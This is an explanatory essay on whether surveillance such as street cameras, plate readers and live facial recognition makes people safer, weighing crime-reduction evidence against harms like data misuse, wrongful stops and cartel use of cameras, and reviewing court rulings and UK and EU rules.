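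Chalfin and colleagues valued the prevented crimes at about $770,000 a year per development and put the cost of permanent lighting at $200,000 a year, a ratio of nearly 4 to 1. But they expected installation to cost $3 million to $4 million, plus $15,000 a year for electricity. Over the ten years they considered, that comes to between $315,000 and $415,000 a year, which makes the ratio closer to 2 to 1. The $200,000 figure would be about right if the lights lasted 20 years. The benefits also depend on very high values for violent crime, including $324,112 for an armed robbery. If all the crime values were half as high, the lights would roughly break even over ten years.

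Ordinary lighting upgrades also appear to help. In Philadelphia, outdoor street crime at night fell by 15% after the city replaced tens of thousands of street lights with brighter ones, according to Penn Today. *Illuminating Crime Prevention* found fewer offences at night after a similar programme in Washington, DC, with most of the drop in offences committed for money. Neither city chose the streets at random. A critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer cited British research in which crime did not rise after councils dimmed or switched off lights. Both findings could be right, since a quiet British street has much less crime to prevent than a New York housing development.

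The published returns on these schemes aren't directly comparable, because the American and British studies value crimes differently and lighting mainly targets outdoor crime at night. A city may not have to choose just one, since better light makes camera footage more useful.

### How can surveillance put people in danger?

In 2018, a hacker working for Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel used Mexico City's street cameras to follow an FBI official and identify the people the official met. The cartel then intimidated and in some cases killed potential informants and witnesses. The US Justice Department's inspector general disclosed this in an audit of the FBI, which Reuters covered in *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025).

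Longer extracts in CyberScoop's *Hacker helped kill FBI sources, witnesses in El Chapo case* attribute the claim about the killings to an FBI case agent, who had learned of the hacker from someone connected to the cartel. The extracts don't include the number of deaths or how the hacker got access to the cameras. The hacker also had the official's call records and phone location, so the cartel might have found some of the victims without the cameras.

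The FBI was slow to prepare for this kind of threat. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG, 2025) found little awareness across the bureau that adversaries could combine data from many sources to identify its staff and operations. After the inspector general raised the problem in 2022, the FBI's director classed it as a top-tier risk and the bureau introduced mandatory training. The inspector general still found gaps in how the bureau assessed the threat.

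Systems built for wiretaps can also expose the investigations they serve. American phone companies must be able to intercept calls when a court orders it. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several phone companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign spy who learned from these requests that he was being watched could flee, destroy evidence or mislead investigators. The agencies did not name any investigation that failed because of the breach, so the damage to public safety is unknown.

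Police officers sometimes misuse surveillance systems they are authorized to access. The Wichita Eagle reported in 2024 that the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, had used Flock license plate readers to look up his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new partner's 64 times in about four months. An officer who stalks someone can use this access to learn where the victim now lives, works or spends the night, and the victim may be afraid to report him to his own colleagues.

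Police employees have misused other databases too. In 2016, the Associated Press found more than 325 cases over three years in which American police employees were fired, suspended or resigned for misusing confidential databases. Some had looked up romantic partners, while others were curious about a neighbour or a celebrity. The true number was certainly higher, because many agencies kept no count and some misuse goes unnoticed. Newer systems usually log each search, which is how investigators could count the Kansas chief's, but logs deter misuse only if someone checks them.

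### Does surveillance discourage people from going to the police?

Surveillance could make crime harder to solve if it discourages victims and witnesses from coming forward. An undocumented immigrant may fear that calling the police will lead to deportation, and a witness may fear that cameras outside a police station will reveal who talked. No strong study seems to have tested whether street cameras or facial recognition have this effect.

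The best related evidence comes from deportation policy. The economist Elisa Jácome found that Hispanic residents of Dallas reported about 4% more crimes after the US government decided in 2015 to focus deportation on people convicted of serious offences. Police kept sharing arrested people's fingerprints with immigration officials, so the main change was in how officials used the data. This suggests that people respond to what they think the state will do with information about them, though it doesn't show how they respond to cameras.

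People may also avoid other sources of help. The sociologist Sarah Brayne found in 2014 that Americans who had been in trouble with the police were more likely than similar people to avoid hospitals, banks and other institutions that keep records, but no more likely to avoid religious or voluntary groups. This fits a fear of being tracked, but people who have been in trouble with the police may differ from others in ways that surveys miss.

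In a 2008 poll of about 1,000 Germans, 52% said they probably wouldn't phone or email a drug counsellor, psychotherapist or marriage counsellor, because a new law required companies to keep records of such contacts. Opponents of the law commissioned the poll, and people often don't do what they tell pollsters they would, so it is weak evidence of how many people went without help.

Visible cameras can also encourage people to report crime, which may be why Cambridge's police figures looked so bad after the city installed cameras. In Denver, the criminologist Barak Ariel found that people made more emergency calls on quieter residential streets where officers wore body cameras, but not in crime hotspots. Body cameras also record the police, so they may build trust in a way that fixed cameras do not.

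In surveys in China, denser camera networks were associated with greater satisfaction with the government. The College of Policing reports that seven studies of hotspot patrols, the main alternative, also found little sign of harm to relations with the public.

If surveillance discouraged people from reporting crime, it would seem to reduce crime more than it does. Suppose an area gets cameras that prevent no crime, but 4% fewer victims call the police. Recorded crime would then fall by about 4%, nearly a third of the average effect in the 2019 camera review.

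### Can these harms be weighed against the crimes prevented?

Deaths are, in principle, the easiest harm to compare with crimes prevented. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety measures. At $4,630 per theft, one death is equivalent to roughly 2,800 thefts, about as many crimes as Medellín's cameras would prevent in five years if they stayed as effective as they were in the study. But a city can't predict how often a criminal will use its cameras to find and kill someone, and there is no count of victims in the Mexican case.

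Some wrongful arrests can be counted because they lead to public lawsuits and compensation. Detroit, for example, paid Robert Williams $300,000 in a settlement. But the known cases are only a minimum, and a settlement may not match the harm.

Nobody has a usable figure for the damage done by Salt Typhoon, or for crimes that victims don't report because of surveillance. These harms could be large or close to zero, but omitting them from a cost-benefit analysis means counting them as zero.

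Misuse by police officers would be much easier to measure. Forces could take a random sample of searches and check whether each was made for a genuine case. If auditors checked 1,000 searches and found no misuse, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. Police in England and Wales run more than 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on their national database, so there could still be up to about 75 improper searches a month.

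## Must people give up privacy to be safer?

People must sometimes give up privacy to be safer, but less often than the trade-off claim implies. A street camera can't deter thieves without filming everyone else, so some loss of privacy comes with the benefit. But brighter lights in New York reduced crime without identifying anyone. Losing privacy also doesn't always make people safer, as when the NSA collected most Americans' phone records for years with almost no benefit. A more useful question is whether a particular intrusion, such as keeping data for a year instead of deleting it at once, makes people safer than a milder version would.

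### What has to be true for the trade to exist?

The trade-off claim holds for a particular measure only if four premises are true:

1. The measure reduces crime.
2. A less intrusive version would reduce crime less.
3. The privacy that people lose was not itself keeping them safe.
4. Gains for some people can be weighed against losses for others.

Ordinary street cameras reduce crime by about 13% on average, but there is no good evidence yet that live facial recognition does.

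The comparison with a less intrusive version matters most, because people have to give up privacy only if that version would make them less safe. During London's rail trial, officers made 13 arrests, none of them because of a face match, and the police reported that crime fell while the operations were running. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that the police attributed the fall to wider policing and the extra officers. If they are right, the same officers would have achieved as much without scanning anyone.

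Privacy can also protect people from crime. It protected the FBI's informants in Mexico City until a drug cartel used the street cameras to find them. The benefits and harms of surveillance often fall on different people. Nearly all of Detroit's facial recognition searches were for Black men, so Black men bore most of the risk of a wrong match, while anyone in the city could benefit from an arrest.

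### Does more security eventually mean less liberty?

The best-known defence of the trade-off is *Terror in the Balance*, by the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007). They argued that governments should assess security measures by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and that judges should rarely interfere during an emergency.

Their model has a "security-liberty frontier". A policy is on the frontier if no other available policy offers at least as much of both security and liberty, and more of one. Suppose a town's cameras prevent 100 crimes a year and the police keep the footage for a year (the numbers are invented). If keeping it for only a month would also prevent 100, the town is below the frontier and can have more privacy without more crime. If keeping it for a month would prevent only 95, the town has to decide whether preventing five more crimes justifies storing footage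 for eleven more months.

Vermeule's *Security and Liberty* (2014) makes a strong argument because it concedes that some policies are below the frontier and that changing them could improve both security and liberty. Vermeule argued that critics who point to such policies are agreeing with the trade-off model. He is right that some frontier must exist, since no government can increase both goods forever.

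But a particular camera may not be on the frontier. Posner and Vermeule assumed that a "rational and well-functioning government" would already be on it when an emergency began. By this they meant a government that makes no systematic errors, wants to maximise the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as to restrict it during one, according to extracts in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007). The British councils that bid for camera money without a clear purpose and put some cameras behind trees don't fit this description well.

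Posner and Vermeule answered complaints about government mistakes by arguing that judges have less information than officials and would probably do no better. That may be a good reason for judges to defer to officials, but it doesn't make the policy efficient. A legislature, a regulator or a researcher with access to the data can still find the waste.

They also rejected the "ratchet" theory, which holds that governments expand their powers in emergencies and never give them back. They saw no mechanism that would make such policies spread into new areas. American surveillance gives them some support, since the FBI's searches for Americans in the Section 702 data fell by 94% in three years. Facial recognition in Britain fits their view less well. In October 2026, the government published plans to use live cameras for administrative immigration enforcement (The Dispute Index, *Home Office defends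 immigration facial recognition; groups object*, 2026). Ministers had justified the cameras to the public mainly as a way to catch dangerous criminals.

### Is facial recognition worse than the policing it replaces?

The law professor Jane Bambauer defends facial recognition in *Facial Recognition as a Less-Bad Option*. She argues that critics should compare it with what police would otherwise do, and that other methods also invade privacy and lead to mistakes.

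Suppose officers are looking for one man in a crowd of 10,000 and have only his photograph. They might question 20 men who look a little like him. Facial recognition software would scan all 10,000 faces, but at the false alert rates recorded in Essex it would probably flag no one by mistake. Many people would prefer the software, since it would spare 20 men from police questioning in exchange for a brief, small loss of privacy for everyone in the crowd.

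Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* similarly argues that nobody could object if police posted scores of officers with perfect memories at a public event to look for up to 800 wanted people, so police should be allowed to have a computer do the same job more cheaply.

The low cost is part of the problem. No officer has a perfect memory, and officers are expensive, so police have had to save this kind of search for the people they most want to find. With a cheap search, they can also look for people they would never have assigned an officer to find, such as the woman arrested in Croydon more than 20 years after she missed a court date. In her case, there probably wasn't a more intrusive search for the cameras to replace.

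Bambauer's argument is therefore strongest where the software actually replaces something worse. Police could support it by showing that they stopped fewer people on vague descriptions where they used the vans. It is weaker for photo searches that end in a lineup, because the software adds its own mistakes to those of the witness.

### Who gains and who loses?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003) that the people who lose liberty are often not the people who gain security. He was objecting to the way politicians often speak of balancing "our" liberty against "our" security, since a majority may be making itself safer by limiting the liberty of a minority.

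Totals can hide how unevenly a surveillance scheme's harms are distributed. In an invented example, a town has 1,000 residents, 100 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. A scheme there prevents ten robberies, spread evenly across the population, and leads to ten mistaken stops, five of them involving people from the minority.

| Residents | Robberies prevented | Mistaken stops |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (900) | 9 | 5 |
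| Minority (100) | 1 | 5 |
| Whole town | 10 | 10 |

The scheme prevents one robbery for each mistaken stop in the town as a whole. It prevents almost two per mistaken stop for the majority, but only one for every five mistaken stops for the minority.

In February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who tries to keep young people away from violence, with his brother. The brother was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. This account comes from the High Court's judgment on a challenge Thompson helped to bring, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

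Posner and Vermeule, replying to a version of Waldron's objection, accepted that voters are self-interested but thought a majority could just as easily demand too much liberty as too much security. A minority may also gain more than its share of the benefit if its members are more often victims of crime. If six of the ten robberies prevented in the example would have had minority victims, the scheme would look much fairer. Waldron's objection means that a government can't justify an unequal measure by its total effect alone, but it doesn't rule out every such measure.

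Some critics refuse to weigh privacy against safety at all. Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called scanning everyone who walks past "fundamentally un-British" because of the presumption of innocence. That presumption mainly concerns who has to prove guilt at a trial, so it does not exactly fit a scan that matches nobody and leads to no accusation. It fits Thompson's treatment much better, because he had to show officers that he was not the man they wanted.

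### Is privacy itself a kind of security?

People often quote Benjamin Franklin's line that those who give up essential liberty for a little temporary safety deserve neither. In *Against A Crude Balance*, Wittes explains that Franklin was writing about a tax dispute. The family that owned Pennsylvania offered money to defend the frontier, but only if the colony's assembly accepted that it couldn't tax the family's land. The liberty Franklin meant included the assembly's ability to fund the colony's defence, so giving it up could have made the colony less safe.

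Wittes calls the relationship between liberty and security a "hostile symbiosis", in which each depends on the other and also threatens it. For example, a woman hiding from a violent former partner needs police who can find him, but she also needs to be sure that he can't use a police database to find her.

Vermeule answered that treating liberty as part of security changes the labels but leaves the trade-off intact. He is right in principle, since anyone using the frontier model can subtract the crimes that surveillance makes possible from the crimes it prevents, and plot the difference. But that subtraction matters a great deal in practice. If a plate-reader network prevents ten thefts and helps one stalker find his victim, a government that counts only the thefts will overestimate how much safer the network has made people. The network may even have made them less safe overall.

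### Does protecting privacy mean giving up the technology?

In *Nothing to Hide* (2011), the law professor Daniel Solove argued that protecting privacy usually means adding a warrant, an audit or a time limit to a surveillance measure, rather than abolishing it. He therefore thought debates should weigh the safeguard against any security lost by adding it, instead of weighing the measure's whole benefit against the harm to privacy, as they usually do.

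Suppose a wiretapping programme stops ten crimes a year, and a warrant rule would delay investigators enough for one of those crimes to happen. With the rule in place, the programme would still stop the other nine. Solove's point seriously weakens the case of politicians who defend a surveillance power by listing everything it has achieved.

Sometimes, though, a safeguard nearly ends the use of the technology. Detroit's police almost stopped running facial recognition searches after they accepted stricter rules. How much this reduced public safety, if at all, depends on how many of the lost searches would have solved shootings and how many would have produced bad leads.

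### What do longer retention and longer watchlists buy?

The effects of safeguards are easiest to see when the camera stays the same and only the rules change. Suppose police scan a million faces in a year. Two hundred belong to wanted people, 20 of whom are suspected of violence. The police can use a watchlist of 180 violent suspects or one of 1,800 people wanted for anything. They can also delete unmatched faces at once or keep them for a year.

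These numbers are invented, but the accuracy figures are based on the tests of the Essex software. The software finds 70% of the people on the list who pass the cameras, about midway between the two test results, and with the longer list it produces one false alert per 57,000 faces. Suppose also that detectives who could search the stored faces would solve three cases they otherwise wouldn't.

| Watchlist | Unmatched faces | Violent suspects found | Other wanted people found | False alerts | Extra cases solved later |
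|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent suspects | Deleted at once | 14 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Violent suspects | Kept for a year | 14 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone wanted | Deleted at once | 14 | 126 | 18 | 0 |
| Everyone wanted | Kept for a year | 14 | 126 | 18 | 3 |

If facial recognition is used only to catch wanted people as they walk past, storing the faces adds no security, because the software has already compared each one with the watchlist.

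Storing surveillance data helps only with later investigations, and most of that benefit may come soon after the data is collected. If nine in ten of detectives' searches concern the past month, shortening the storage limit from a year to a month would preserve about 90% of the benefit while cutting the amount of stored data by more than 90%. The older data might still help solve an important case, but on average it adds little safety for the privacy people give up.

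The Met's policy is close to immediate deletion. According to Holgate and Farbey, it deletes even the video within 31 days, with few exceptions. Police usually store plate reads, however. Slobogin and Brayne point out that stored reads can reveal a driver's usual journeys and where he parks overnight. At the one large agency with good records, plate readers helped solve about 1% of eligible cases.

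A longer watchlist can make people safer. In the example, it leads police to stop about 142 more people, 126 of them wanted and 16 by mistake. If half of the 126 are active shoplifters and arresting each one prevents two thefts, the longer list prevents 126 thefts. If all 126 have already given up crime, police make the same number of stops but prevent no crimes.

The Home Office reports that police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 stops may have deterred some of the men from offending in the crowd, or may only have interrupted people who were obeying the rules. Adding people with immigration problems to a watchlist is harder to defend as crime prevention, because many of them are not suspected of any crime. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens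 in Britain, also warned that errors in immigration records could lead to the wrong people being flagged.

A shorter watchlist doesn't reduce the number of passers-by scanned. The rail police restricted their list to people linked to serious crimes such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault, and set a high threshold for alerts. Both choices protected the public from unnecessary stops, but they also meant that half a million scans produced no arrests to justify them. A narrow list makes sense only where the people on it are likely to pass the cameras.

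### Do people think they are making a trade?

Many people don't believe they are giving up privacy for safety, according to a 2012 study by Vincenzo Pavone and Sara Degli Esposti. They analysed focus groups and questionnaires from a European project on surveillance and found two main attitudes. People who distrusted the authorities thought surveillance invaded their privacy without making them safer, while people who trusted the authorities thought it made them safer without affecting their privacy.

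Support for surveillance in polls may not mean that people are willing to give up privacy. Ipsos surveyed 970 adults in England and Wales in February 2026. In *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, its research director interpreted support for facial recognition as a sign that security was a priority for many people "despite privacy considerations". Some supporters may have put security ahead of privacy, but others may have seen no privacy problem at all.

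Recent polls find broad support and widespread worry:

| Survey | Support | Worry |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, January 2026 | Almost 80% comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists | Only about 55% trust the police with the technology |
| London, 2026 | 70% support some police use | About two-thirds fear wrongful arrests, and 62% worry about how images are stored |
| Britain, May 2026 | Not known | Over 60% fear being wrongly implicated, and almost 60% see a step towards a surveillance state |

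The figures come from *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught by 'Big Brother'* (Policing Insight, Jaffer, and McDonald, 2026). A company that sells "privacy-first" face verification commissioned the London poll, so the company had an interest in finding that people worry about privacy. The Home Office's survey also found majority support alongside concerns about privacy, misuse and mistakes.

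Pavone and Degli Esposti's two groups don't fully explain these results. In the London poll, 70% supported some use and 62% worried about how images are stored, so at least 32% did both. These people seem to see both a benefit and a risk, but they may not accept the trade as politicians describe it. More than half of Londoners wanted police to use the technology only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards, which is close to Solove's position. And 72% wanted the public to have a say.

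Polls can't show whether surveillance works, and people's support may depend on believing that it does. A better survey would tell respondents how uncertain the effect on crime is and then ask what surveillance they would accept.

### How do courts decide whether an intrusion is justified?

Lawyers address the same problem by asking whether an interference with privacy is necessary and proportionate. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and allows a government to interfere with it only "in accordance with the law" and when necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as preventing crime.

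In the leading British case on facial recognition, Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over two deployments in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) sets out four questions for judging proportionality. Three of them roughly match premises of the trade-off claim.

| Legal question | Matching premise | What happened in the appeal |
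|---|---|---|
| Is the aim important enough to limit a right? | None | Nobody disputed it |
| Is the measure rationally connected to the aim? | The measure reduces crime | Nobody disputed it |
| Could a less intrusive measure have worked without unacceptably compromising the aim? | A less intrusive version would reduce crime less | Bridges's lawyers made no argument on it |
| Is there a fair balance between the individual and the community? | Gains and losses can be weighed | The court said yes |

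The court therefore never had to decide whether the cameras reduced crime or whether ordinary policing would have worked just as well. A "rational connection" is also a much weaker requirement than a measured effect. Finding wanted people is plainly connected to preventing crime, even if nobody knows how much crime it prevents.

Bridges still won. The court ruled the deployments unlawful because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. It also considered proportionality, although it didn't need to, and found the effect on Bridges negligible. In one deployment the cameras led to two arrests, and in the other they spotted someone who had made a bomb threat against the same event a year earlier.

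Bridges's lawyers argued that the court should count the effect on everyone scanned. The judges replied that a very slight impact doesn't become weightier because other people experience it too, and that the balance is "not a question of simple multiplication". Their reasoning is questionable, because the benefits to the community also come from adding up what happens to many people. The judges did accept that a court might consider everyone affected when someone challenges a general policy.

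However, adding up the scans might not have helped Bridges. Essex Police scanned about 21,600 faces for each arrest before they paused their deployments. If being scanned were as bad as losing a penny, the loss of privacy would total £216 per arrest, which many people would think worth it. If it were as bad as losing £1, the total would be £21,600. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how bad being scanned is, and people who object to it in principle would reject any price.

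### Why didn't the London case settle the question?

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's newer September 2024 policy. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy has clear enough rules on why, where and against whom police may use the cameras, and an officer must assess whether each deployment is proportionate.

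The ruling doesn't show that the cameras are proportionate, because the claimants argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion. The judges refused to consider expert reports on the cameras' geographical reach and effectiveness, since these couldn't help to answer whether the policy did so. They also declined to consider the possible consequences of permanent cameras like those in Croydon, because they thought this would be speculation. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) concludes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants want to appeal, and Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* asks for donations to pay for it.

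The policy's definition of a crime hotspot is clear but not strict. An area a few hundred metres across qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. About a quarter of areas therefore qualify on crime rate alone, however safe the district is. If the areas where crime is rising fastest are all different ones, about half qualify. Police must meet other conditions too, and they have far too few cameras to cover every hotspot. But choosing areas where crime has just risen sharply could also make the cameras look more effective than they are, because crime there may fall back towards its usual level anyway, an effect known as regression to the mean.

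### What limits do lawmakers set?

The European Union's AI Act is much stricter. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Those serious crimes must be on a fixed list, which includes murder, rape and armed robbery, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance, and national law must allow it.

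European lawmakers thus decided in advance that catching ordinary thieves doesn't justify scanning a crowd. The same rule in Britain would rule out many of the arrests that police there now make with cameras. Nobody knows whether it would also lead to more crime, because nobody knows how much crime the cameras prevent.

Britain is taking a looser approach. In November 2026, the government promised a law that would let police use facial recognition only when it was proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning that officers believed wanted people could be in the area. That condition may exclude very little. In Essex, roughly two in 10,000 people who passed the cameras were on a watchlist, so officers could reasonably believe that a wanted person might turn up on almost any busy street. A rule requiring them to expect particular people would be much tighter.

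The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said that finding people with unpaid parking fines, for example, would be a disproportionate use. It is harder to judge whether it would be proportionate to look for shoplifters, people who missed a court date or people who have overstayed a visa.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) also promises an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards. In extreme cases, the body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police and businesses will have separate codes of practice.

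It is less clear whether anyone will have to show that the cameras work. The Home Office's *Options assessment* lists several topics for the consultation, including how far the technologies interfere with people's rights "versus the seriousness of harm they seek to prevent". Police looking for rapists are seeking to prevent very serious harm even if they find none. A stricter test would measure how much harm police actually prevent with the cameras, and how much they would prevent with fewer scans or none.

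In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether each use of the technology was effective. The answers will have to wait for the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced in Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.
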